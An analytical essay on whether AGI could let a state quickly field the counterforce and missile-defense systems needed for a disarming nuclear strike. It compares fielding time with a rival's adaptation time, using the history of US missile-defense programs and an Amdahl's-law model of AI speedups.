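# The time lag between AGI and fielded counterforce and missile defense systems

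## What a disarming strike requires and why timing matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work, including research and engineering. Some analysts expect that the first state to have it could design ways to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, and to shoot down the few missiles the rival still managed to fire. The state would then have to test these systems, mass-produce them, deploy them in orbit or at sea, and convince its head of government that they work. The rival could use this time to notice and respond. Whether AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence therefore depends heavily on how long the lag is compared with the time the rival needs.

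### How nuclear deterrence works

A state deters an opponent by making an act look too harmful to the opponent itself or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. While both sides have this capability, neither can attack the other's homeland without risking the destruction of its own cities, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. The size of an arsenal matters much less than how much of it would survive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an example. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet he argues that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

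Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike" in older jargon, is a counterforce attack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate.

Nuclear states guard against a disarming strike by spreading their weapons over launch platforms with different weaknesses. Silos are hardened shafts in the ground. Their locations are known, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles can launch soon after an order. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire a nuclear missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. Some states also have bombers, which can take off at short notice.

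The mix differs from country to country. In a March 2026 podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers-research nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that Britain relies on submarines alone. They said Russia and China have mobile launchers, while the United States has none because the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the highway. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists 300 launchers for China's DF-26, a road-mobile missile with a range of 4,000 kilometers, but only 100 nuclear warheads for them. An attacker who could not tell which launchers had nuclear warheads would have to track all 300.

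A ballistic missile launched before it can be destroyed passes through three phases of flight. In the boost phase, its engines burn. In the midcourse phase, its warheads coast through space, perhaps among decoys, and in the terminal phase they descend on the target. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. An interceptor is a missile or orbiting vehicle that destroys an incoming missile or warhead, usually by collision, and engineers design each type for a particular phase. The United States has worked almost entirely on midcourse and terminal defense, according to *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

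The United States has 44 interceptors that can defend its homeland against intercontinental missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that they cannot stop a Russian or Chinese attack and were not intended to. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, puts each interceptor's chance of destroying a warhead at 55 percent. By a rough calculation, firing four at every warhead raises that chance to 96 percent if misses are independent (1 − 0.45⁴). But 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

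### What the attacker must achieve at the same moment

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) sets out six requirements for a disarming strike, and the attacker has to meet all of them together.

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. The attacker must track every SSBN at sea in real time and destroy them all within minutes. Even an attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, independently, would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

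Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once located, but they can move before the warhead arrives. Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime and disperse them when tension rises, so a strike without warning would catch them at known locations. Pimpale therefore considers an "out of the blue" attack the most technically feasible. The attacker would still have two hard tasks, finding the few submarines on patrol and hitting everything else before it can launch.

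Destroying silos is part of that second job. The attacker has to hit each silo accurately and in time, because the victim may launch on warning, firing its retaliatory missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. Pimpale lists suppressing launch on warning separately. Submarines firing from near the victim's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while by Pimpale's estimate the victim's leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks or strikes on the leadership might delay that order further, but they might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain orders to retaliate if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to have been destroyed.

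The attacker must intercept whatever survives the first strike. A stronger missile defense eases the other requirements, because the first strike can miss more weapons. Pimpale treats missile defense as what makes the whole scheme viable, and envisions roughly 100,000 interceptors in low orbit and thousands of cheap ones on the ground.

The sixth requirement is political willingness to strike. Leaders have held back from nuclear use partly because of a taboo, and even a perfect counterforce strike with Cold War weapons would have killed tens of millions through fallout. Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce deaths to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for a leader to consider. Industrial production cannot create this willingness, but the rest of the timing problem concerns hardware, software and trust in them.

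### Fielding time against adaptation time

Winter-Levy puts the timing question as a comparison of two speeds: how fast, in calendar months or years, AI progress turns into military advantage, and how fast the threatened states adapt. It helps to write this out with a single clock for both sides, starting when the leading state has a usable design idea. A window of vulnerability, a period in which the leader could disarm the rival, opens only if

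F < N + A

Fielding time, F, runs from the design idea until the owner has deployed the system in the needed numbers and trusts it. N is the time until the rival notices the threat. Adaptation time, A, is how long the rival then needs to restore its ability to retaliate. If the window for a disarming strike opens, it stays open for N + A − F.

Fielding time has five stages. Design produces drawings, software and prototypes. Testing shows whether the prototypes work, and many go back for changes. Production makes the hundreds or thousands of copies that the plan needs, and deployment puts them into orbit, into the sea or onto bases. Validation gives a political leader grounds to trust the assembled system. Fearon doubts that anyone could complete this last stage, because a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Stages can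 overlap (a factory may start work before the final test flight), so F is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which may be shorter than the sum of the stages.

The following table gives invented figures for one leader and two possible rivals. For simplicity, the stages in the table run one after another.

| Months (invented figures) | Slow rival | Quick rival |
|---|---|---|
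| Design | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 6 | 6 |
| Production | 12 | 12 |
| Deployment | 8 | 8 |
| Validation | 4 | 4 |
| Fielding time, F | 36 | 36 |
| Time to notice, N | 14 | 8 |
| Adaptation time, A | 30 | 18 |
| N + A | 44 | 26 |
| Result | 8-month window | No window |

Against the slow rival, the leader has a trusted force at month 36 and the rival recovers at month 44, which leaves a window of eight months. Against the quick rival there is no window, because the rival finishes adapting at month 26, ten months before the leader is ready. If AGI eliminated the design stage, fielding time would fall to 30 months, which is still too long. To open a window against the quick rival, the leader would also have to save more than four months in testing, production, deployment or validation, which require factories, rockets and people as well as thought.

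A real disarming strike needs several new systems, which tends to favor the rival, because the attacker has to wait for the slowest system it cannot do without, while the rival may need only one kind of weapon to survive. If the interceptors took 36 months but the submarine-tracking network took 60, F would be 60, and even the slow rival would be safe with 16 months to spare. The attacker can partly offset this by relying more on whichever of the two it can field sooner. Strategists also disagree about how much surviving retaliation is enough to deter, and a leader who would accept the loss of a city or two needs less from every system.

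The inequality leaves out an important requirement, that the rival's fix must last. An attacker who can answer each countermeasure within months may reopen a window that had closed.

### Two estimates of the lag

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the attacker is at a disadvantage. They say missile defenses take years to develop, and adversaries will respond in the meantime. Many of the available responses are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a state that has lost the AI race can still protect its arsenal. The attacker needs near certainty about every submarine, truck and silo at once. Even if the technology changed overnight, testing it, revising military doctrine and getting through the bureaucracy would take longer. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that an arsenal can become vulnerable for a time. The US Navy could track Soviet submarines relatively easily for stretches between the 1960s and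 the 1980s, partly because Moscow was slow to adapt. Lalwani also grants that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or months, "could really change the calculus".

Pimpale estimates a breakout within 2 to 5 years of one state gaining a sufficient AI lead. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, but the estimate would apply equally if the lead came sooner. It does not assume superintelligence or progress in robotics. Pimpale argues that the needed technologies are already known but have cost too much, and that AI could automate most of the engineering, integration and management work that makes them expensive. Pimpale frames this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can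 add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If the interceptor's cost fell to $100,000 while the laggard's missile stayed at $1 million, the leader could outbuild any expansion of the rival's arsenal. The 2-to-5-year figure deserves some caution because Pimpale describes the analysis as qualitative and notes that physical experiments would at some point limit how much even unlimited AI could speed up development.

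The two sides are closer on fielding time than they sound, since two to five years is consistent with "years". They disagree mainly about the right-hand side of the inequality. Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier to maintain than a defense against it. Given these concessions, the argument for a breakout holds only if the leader's superior research lets it defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that contest to continue as it has for 80 years, with neither side keeping an advantage for long.

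Pimpale also considers a leader that disguises its preparations, for example by passing off an orbital weapon as a space data center. This would lengthen N, but spies might expose the deception. The leader could instead build openly and hope that the rival gives in without a war. The rival would then have warning from the start, and the leader would have to win on speed and cost alone.

### Temptation for the leader, fear for the laggard

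*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if deterrence holds, the winner of an AGI race will not "rule the world", whatever else it gains. If deterrence looks likely to fail, the paper adds, threatened states may try to save it in dangerous ways, such as setting their arsenals to launch automatically.

The length of the lag also affects whether anyone would start a war over AGI. A preventive attack is a use of force to head off an expected shift in the balance of power. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for such attacks and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. But they found a state relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They cover preventive war in general,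 and most ways to fight one fall well short of a disarming strike. They do, however, weigh what an attacker stands to lose, and against a nuclear-armed rival the largest loss would come from retaliation. A window of vulnerability would reduce that loss for a few months or years. A leader who held a monopoly, saw the window and expected it to close would have a reason to attack that no leader has while F exceeds N + A.

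What leaders believe about these quantities may matter more than their true values. Burdette and Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, say preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace of AGI than on decision-makers' expectations about it. If a lagging state thinks the leading state will field its systems in one year when it will really take ten, it may attack data centers or put its own missiles on a hair trigger. The leading state can make the opposite mistake and trust a system that was not adequately validated. Fearon guesses that a premeditated strike would remain unlikely even if AGI improved its odds of success,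 and that the greater risk would come in an intense crisis, with each side afraid that the other was about to strike first.

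## How long US missile defense programs have taken

The United States has been trying to shoot down long-range missiles since the 1950s, and we can use that record to check guesses about fielding time, F. The table below counts from the first formal study, proposal, program office or contract to the first unit in service. This makes the programs look faster, because F does not end with the first unit.

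| Program | Start | First in service | Elapsed | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nike-Zeus through Safeguard | 1955 | 1975 | 20 years | A full redesign, then two changes of mission |
| Brilliant Pebbles | About 1987 | Never | Ended 1993 | Early test failures, then a change of politics |
| THAAD | 1992 | 2008 | 16 years | Failed tests and a redesign |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | 1997 | 2004 | 7 years | A treaty and a deferred decision; many repairs came after deployment |
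| Redesigned Kill Vehicle | 2014 | Never | Ended 2019 | Design faults |
| Next Generation Interceptor | 2021 | 2030 (planned) | 9 years (planned) | Rocket motor, guidance and sensor problems |

### From Nike-Zeus to THAAD

In 1955 the Army asked Bell Laboratories to study a defense against ballistic missiles. The resulting interceptor, Nike-Zeus, carried a nuclear warhead, so it only had to get close to its target, which it did in a 1962 test. But its mechanically steered radars could follow only a few objects at once and could not tell warheads from decoys. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara declined to deploy the system and instead funded a successor with electronically steered radars and a second, much faster interceptor to stop warheads in their last seconds of flight.

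The mission then changed twice. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a thin defense of cities. In 1969 the Nixon administration turned it into Safeguard, a defense of missile silos, partly because residents near the planned city sites objected to the nuclear interceptors. One site in North Dakota, with 100 interceptors, entered service in 1975, and the Army shut most of it down the following year after Congress voted to close it. That single site took six years from Nixon's decision, even though its interceptors were already in flight testing when he made it.

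Brilliant Pebbles ended too soon to show much about how long such a project takes. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed it around 1987 as a swarm of small interceptors in low orbit that would hit missiles mainly in the boost phase. Early flight tests went badly. The Soviet collapse removed much of the reason for the program, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade its deployment, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

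Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a truck-mounted system against shorter-range missiles, comes closer to a pure case of engineering delay. The Army wanted it quickly after the 1991 Gulf War and signed a development contract in 1992, but the interceptor missed in its first six attempts before hitting a target in 1999. In 1998 a panel under the retired Air Force general Larry Welch called the pattern in THAAD and similar programs a "rush to failure". Managers had cut back ground testing to save time, then discovered problems in flight that ground tests could have caught. Lockheed Martin redesigned the missile, flight tests resumed in 2005, and the Army activated the first battery in 2008.

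### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) now defends the American homeland with 44 interceptors. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the Pentagon formed a joint program office in April 1997 with the goals of an integrated test in 1999 and deployment by 2003.

The first intercept came in 1999, in a test that did not use the sensors, battle management or command system that a real defense would depend on. Instead, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target. The kill vehicle, the part that separates from the rocket and steers itself into the warhead, then homed in on its own.

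President Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next administration. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a year later ordered an initial defense by 2004. The Missile Defense Agency, which Congress and the Pentagon had exempted from the usual process for setting requirements, met the deadline with five interceptors in the ground in Alaska, only a year later than the 1997 plan had called for.

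The agency managed this by deploying before it had finished testing. In *Missile Defense* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, dates the first tests of interceptors in their operational configuration to 2006. By then the first interceptors had been in their silos for two years. The agency later installed an upgraded kill vehicle that had not yet hit a target. The new vehicle missed twice in 2010 and did not hit a target until 2014.

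Policy changes also slowed the build-up. The Obama administration cut the planned force from 44 interceptors to 30, then reversed itself in 2013, and the agency installed the 44th in November 2017. The force had taken 13 years to grow from five interceptors to 44, an average of three a year. According to CSIS, 20 of the 44 still carried the oldest type of kill vehicle in 2019. GMD therefore took seven years to reach its first deployment and 20 to reach its planned size, which was meant to defend against only a small attack.

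Sensors were no quicker to field. The Obama administration awarded a contract in 2015 for a large radar in Alaska that would help tell warheads from decoys. Builders finished installing its antennas in November 2020, after a pandemic stoppage, and the Space Force accepted it for operations in December 2025. Of the systems an attacker would have to wait for, a radar might be the slowest to arrive.

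In 2014 the Pentagon proposed a Redesigned Kill Vehicle that would be more reliable and easier to build than the ones it had deployed in a hurry. It hoped to field the new vehicle around 2020, but canceled the work in August 2019 because it judged the design problems too serious or too expensive to fix. The Next Generation Interceptor is now meant to fill that role. If it arrives in 2030, the replacement will have taken 16 years from the first proposal.

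### The Next Generation Interceptor

The Next Generation Interceptor (NGI) is a new rocket carrying several kill vehicles. It offers the best evidence on engineering delay because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared its schedule with those of similar programs before the outcome was known. The Missile Defense Agency awarded the development contracts in 2021 and planned to begin flight tests about six years later. GAO compared this plan with two earlier figures. A 2019 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, found that 24 satellite programs, seven strategic systems and seven kill vehicles had taken about seven years on average from the go-ahead to a first intercept or readiness for launch, with a standard deviation of about one year. The Missile Defense Agency's own 2019 estimate was eight and a half years.

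The Pentagon shortened the schedule from eight and a half years to six by offering the contractors incentives to go faster. Its cost-assessment office warned in 2021 that the schedule was too short given past experience. The plan required three successful intercept tests within two years before production and fielding could proceed. GMD had never had more than two successful tests in a two-year period, and had averaged one intercept test every 1.73 years. At that pace, the third test would come almost three and a half years after the first.

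GAO's doubts have proved largely justified. The 2028 date for fielding has slipped to 2030, and the Missile Defense Agency now aims for a flight test demonstration in 2029. That is about eight years after the contracts, close to what the agency had expected before it tried to speed up the program. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin successfully fired the second-stage motor on a test stand and expected to pass the critical design review, which closes the design phase, by the end of the year, according to Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). The company had already opened a factory for the interceptor in June. Overlapping design and production saves time if the design holds, but causes delays if it has to change.

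Sources disagree somewhat about the causes of the delay. The agency's director, Lt. Gen. Heath Collins, told senators in April 2026 that the move toward manufacturing had exposed problems with the solid rocket motor, the inertial measurement equipment and some of the sensors. Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year* traced the delay to a management decision to drop one of two competing contractors earlier than planned. The length of the delay is also unclear. Defense One put it at 18 months, but in the testimony that CSIS quotes, 18 months is the time since the agency had redrawn its schedule. The two-year slip in the fielding date is a safer measure.

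Neglect explains little of the delay. The Pentagon budgeted for the program at the level its independent cost estimators recommended. The contractors were fully staffed from the start, which officials told GAO is unusual. The military command responsible for homeland defense called the program a priority. It was also the first program that the agency ran in a digital engineering environment, where engineers share one set of models and try to find faults before they build anything. Even so, the motor gave trouble. The cost estimate, above $17 billion, includes development, operation and support, but covers only 20 production interceptors and some test articles.

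### The average for major weapons

Missile defense programs are not unusually slow by Pentagon standards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programs now take just over 12 years on average to go from start to initial operational capability. At that point, some units have a minimal form of the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 had not reached it and were scheduled to take more than 12, and GAO thought further delays were likely.

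These figures mix ships and aircraft with missiles. They also leave out classified programs, and a government would probably classify a system for a disarming strike. The 11-year average covers only programs that delivered something, so it excludes failures such as a new control system for GPS satellites, which the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

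The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is supposed to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, and many of these struggled to get ready in time. The rules do allow programs to move quickly when the technology already works. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of an aircraft the Air Force had flown for decades, went from entering the route to full-rate production within five years.

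Programs that need new technology tend to save time by testing less. The Air Force cut the planned test flights of a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five and still had "effectively zero margin" in its schedule, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reported.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield against attacks by "peer" adversaries as well as small ones. The resulting program, Golden Dome, is the existing project closest to the shield that a disarming strike would need. In September 2026, Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, connects existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike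 on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

The first stage of Golden Dome mostly involves connecting existing equipment. The program's early tests focused on software and on the links that pass data from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Finishing this stage in three and a half years would be quick by the standards above, but it would not give the United States a defense against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

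The Space Force is trying to avoid the usual delays with the orbital interceptors by running a prize competition. Twelve companies, including SpaceX, Anduril and Lockheed Martin, are competing for $3.2 billion in prizes across four milestones. They passed the first milestone in summer 2026 with ground tests, in which some moved data from sensors to interceptors and some demonstrated propulsion. To pass the second, they must show they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, with flights starting in 2027. Each team that succeeds gets $126 million, and the first to do so gets another $40 million.

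In the final test, planned for 2029, a system would have to detect and destroy a missile in flight. Purchases could begin in 2030 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). If every step goes to plan, the government will start buying orbital interceptors five years after the president asked for the shield, with a full constellation still to be built and launched.

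Lack of funding may delay Golden Dome sooner than physical limits do. Congress gave the program $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a bare Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the regular budget. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that a second reconciliation package was unlikely.

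Senate appropriators released their own bill in November. It would add $9.4 billion in regular funds to the $398 million, a little over half of what the Pentagon had asked for in total, and would eliminate the program's separate budget lines. The government was then running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends regular funding but not reconciliation money. Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, was not worried because the program had already committed all of its 2026 money to contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The rest of the Pentagon had moved more slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 package, the department had committed only half of the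 package's defense money.

Legislators also do not know how much the shield will cost or whom it will protect. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield that fulfills the president's order could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein insists on $185 billion. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that at a hearing on September 29, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. The program had first briefed the budget office five days before the hearing.

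### Which delays a determined government could remove

A state that believed an AGI lead gave it a brief chance to escape nuclear deterrence would probably not let a continuing resolution delay its missile defense program, so it matters how much of the historical delay was political. The main episodes divide roughly as follows.

| Episode | Years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel redirected to Safeguard | 1967–1969 | Politics |
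| THAAD failures, redesign and return to flight | 1995–2005 | Engineering |
| GMD deployment deferred until Bush's order | 2000–2002 | Politics |
| GMD force capped at 30 | 2009–2013 | Politics |
| Upgraded GMD kill vehicle repaired | 2010–2014 | Engineering |
| Redesigned Kill Vehicle abandoned | 2014–2019 | Engineering |
| NGI fielding moved from 2028 to 2030 | 2024–2026 | Mostly engineering |

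The categories affect each other. Ordering deployment by a fixed date can cause engineering trouble later, as happened with GMD. The delays also overlap in time, so one cannot simply subtract the political ones from the total. If the Obama administration had kept the plan for 44 interceptors in 2009, the agency would have been filling the extra silos in the same years that it was struggling to make its new kill vehicle hit a target.

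Still, engineering delays are longer than political ones, and they occur even in programs with money and political support. Without political delays, Safeguard and GMD would have entered service some years earlier, but THAAD, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle and the NGI would have benefited much less.

### Polaris and the case for faster programs

All of this evidence comes from peacetime, and the averages may be a poor guide to what a frightened or ambitious state can do. The usual counterexample is Polaris, the first missile that an American submarine could launch from underwater. The Navy won approval for it in December 1956, and the USS George Washington left on the first patrol with 16 missiles in November 1960, just under four years later. In that time, the program developed a new solid-fuel missile, a new warhead, a way to launch from underwater, and a navigation system accurate enough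 to aim from a moving submarine.

Urgency explains much of the difference. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Navy moved up the Polaris schedule and accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first version instead of 1,500. Shipbuilders took an attack submarine already under construction, cut the hull and inserted a section for the missiles. The program had priority for money and skilled people, and its managers worked on all the parts at the same time.

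Like Polaris, the Air Force's Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile based in silos, was fielded quickly. It was approved in early 1958, and the first missiles were on alert in October 1962. By the middle of 1965, 800 were in place. The contrast with GMD's three interceptors a year is strong evidence that the modern pace is partly a choice.

But the haste left faults that would matter less for a deterrent than for a disarming strike. In the mid-1960s inspectors discovered that a safety mechanism in the early Polaris warheads could jam, which might have kept a large share of them from exploding. The Navy had been patrolling for several years with weapons much less reliable than it thought. The Soviet Union was presumably deterred anyway, since even a few working warheads would have destroyed several cities. If an attacker's interceptors had a similar hidden fault, the attacker would discover it only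 when trying to stop the victim's surviving missiles.

GMD was also a crash program for a while. The Missile Defense Agency put interceptors in silos within two years of Bush's order, then spent more than a decade fixing and testing the deployed system. THAAD's managers also hurried but finished late. Polaris and Minuteman are famous because they worked, so a fair sample of crash programs would have a worse record than those two.

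Even the fastest programs took longer to reach full strength than to field their first units. The Navy completed its fleet of 41 Polaris submarines in 1967, more than ten years after approval, and Minuteman took about seven years to reach 800 missiles. If AGI only restored the pace of the late 1950s, the first units would arrive within the two to five years that Pimpale allows for a breakout, but a force of Minuteman's size would take longer. To field forces of that size within five years, the US would have to use AI to build several systems at once, each faster than the fastest large missile program in American history.

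## Which parts of weapons development AI can speed up

Much of the work in a weapons program is mental. Engineers design parts, analyze test data and write software, while other staff prepare documents and negotiate contracts. The rest is physical. Suppliers make parts, technicians assemble test articles (units built for testing, which may destroy them), and crews wait for a slot on a test range before they can fly anything. Qualification tests check that each part survives the heat, vibration and shock it will meet in use. AI could do the mental work far faster than people, but it cannot make the propellant in a rocket motor cure instantly. The time AI saves therefore depends on how much of a program's schedule is taken up by mental work.

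### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation brings smaller and smaller gains, because the remaining part soon takes up most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any project with a fixed amount of work done in sequence:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. If a program takes 12 years, about the recent Pentagon average, and thinking takes 40 percent of that time, AI that does the thinking ten times as fast would cut it from 4.8 years to about half a year. The other 7.2 years would not change, so the program would take about 7.7 years. An infinitely fast AI would save only about another half a year.

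| Share of time that is thinking, p | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 years | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.6 | 8.4 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.8 | 7.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

To finish the program in two years, p, the share of development time that AI can speed up, would have to be 83 percent if AI were infinitely fast, or 93 percent if it were ten times as fast as people. To finish in five years, the long end of Pimpale's estimate for a breakout, p would have to be 58 or 65 percent. Either schedule would leave no time for mass production, because the 12-year average ends when the first units enter service.

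### Shares of cost and shares of time

The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and the evidence about p is indirect. Pimpale argues that aerospace manufacturing involves much more white-collar work than it appears to, citing the financial filings of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test facilities and hardware |
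| Selling, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and components |

If the first two rows were all thinking work and the third all physical work, thinking would make up about half of spending at one company and just under 70 percent at the other. With those figures as p, AI ten times as fast as people would cut a 12-year program to between 4.5 and 6.7 years.

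But a share of cost is a poor guide to a share of time. Lawyers and accountants mostly work in parallel with the engineers, so automating their jobs would save money without making the first flight happen sooner. A program waiting for a test range loses months while spending relatively little. To estimate fielding time, p has to be the share of time spent on thinking in the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which company accounts do not record.

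One of Pimpale's examples has this problem. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, spread over a small number of units. AI could make the research cheaper, but part of the qualification testing is physical. Ordering thousands of star trackers would also lower the unit price, even without AI.

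The opposite error is also possible, because intellectual work that costs little, such as software design, can delay the rest of a program. The Air Force began its program for the Sentinel, a new silo-based missile, in 2016. In 2026 GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor had still not finalized the software design. The first flight is now scheduled for March 2028.

The NGI allows a rough estimate of p. Its design phase, from the 2021 contracts to the review due at the end of 2026, will take five to six of the nine years to planned fielding, or about 60 percent. But much of that phase was physical work. The contractors had to test parts before their preliminary design reviews, and Defense One reported that the program had recently burst-tested a motor case to check how much pressure it can take. Some thinking also comes after the design phase, such as analyzing flight data. A p of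 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable for this program, well below what a two-year schedule would need.

Cheaper engineering can also save time indirectly. GAO's *Next Generation Interceptor Program Should Take Steps to Reduce Risk* (2024) reports that the contractors bought duplicate parts to protect the schedule, which raised costs. The Missile Defense Agency also paid two companies to develop complete designs. Officials did not think they could keep spending money this way to save time. If AI made each design much cheaper, a program could afford to take several into testing and drop the ones that failed.

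### What AI could do by late 2026

Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s and to automate a large part of software and design work in the mid-2030s. Software progress has been faster than this forecast. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an AI agent worked alone for up to five days on each of eight AI research problems, writing and running all the code. It used computing time about 80 percent as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, and its model was not the strongest tested.

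Designing hardware is harder for AI than writing software. Pimpale describes AI hardware design as more speculative because current models often make mistakes in physical reasoning, but attributes this to a lack of training data and expects AI companies to fix it once doing so is profitable. AI also performs worse in science and engineering than in software. The science edition of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, has 70 tasks drawn from real research in the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering. Claude Opus 5, the best model in its first round of testing, solved 30 percent of them. An AGI would by definition do this work as well as human experts, so these results are more relevant to when AGI will arrive than to how much it could then speed up weapons development.

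AI can make the largest difference where answers are easy to check. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They give the example of factoring large numbers, which could break some codes. They estimate that paying a team of mathematicians to pursue one long-shot idea might cost a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. They put the design of shaped charges and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class.

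The undersea example is doubtful. An AI can easily check a detection method against old sonar recordings, but someone has to try it at sea to find out whether it works on a quiet submarine. Generous et al. themselves note that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law treats the physical work as fixed, but good engineers can often learn what they need from fewer tests. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors: how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Test ranges and budgets limit the number of experiments. AI could improve the other two, and the formula can include this:

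overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

The factor k is how much better choices of experiments reduce the physical work. In the 12-year example, with p at 0.4 and s at 10, halving the physical work (k = 2) shortens the program from 7.7 years to 4.1. Shortening it to two years would require a k of about 4.7. Choosing experiments better could therefore save more time than any further increase in thinking speed.

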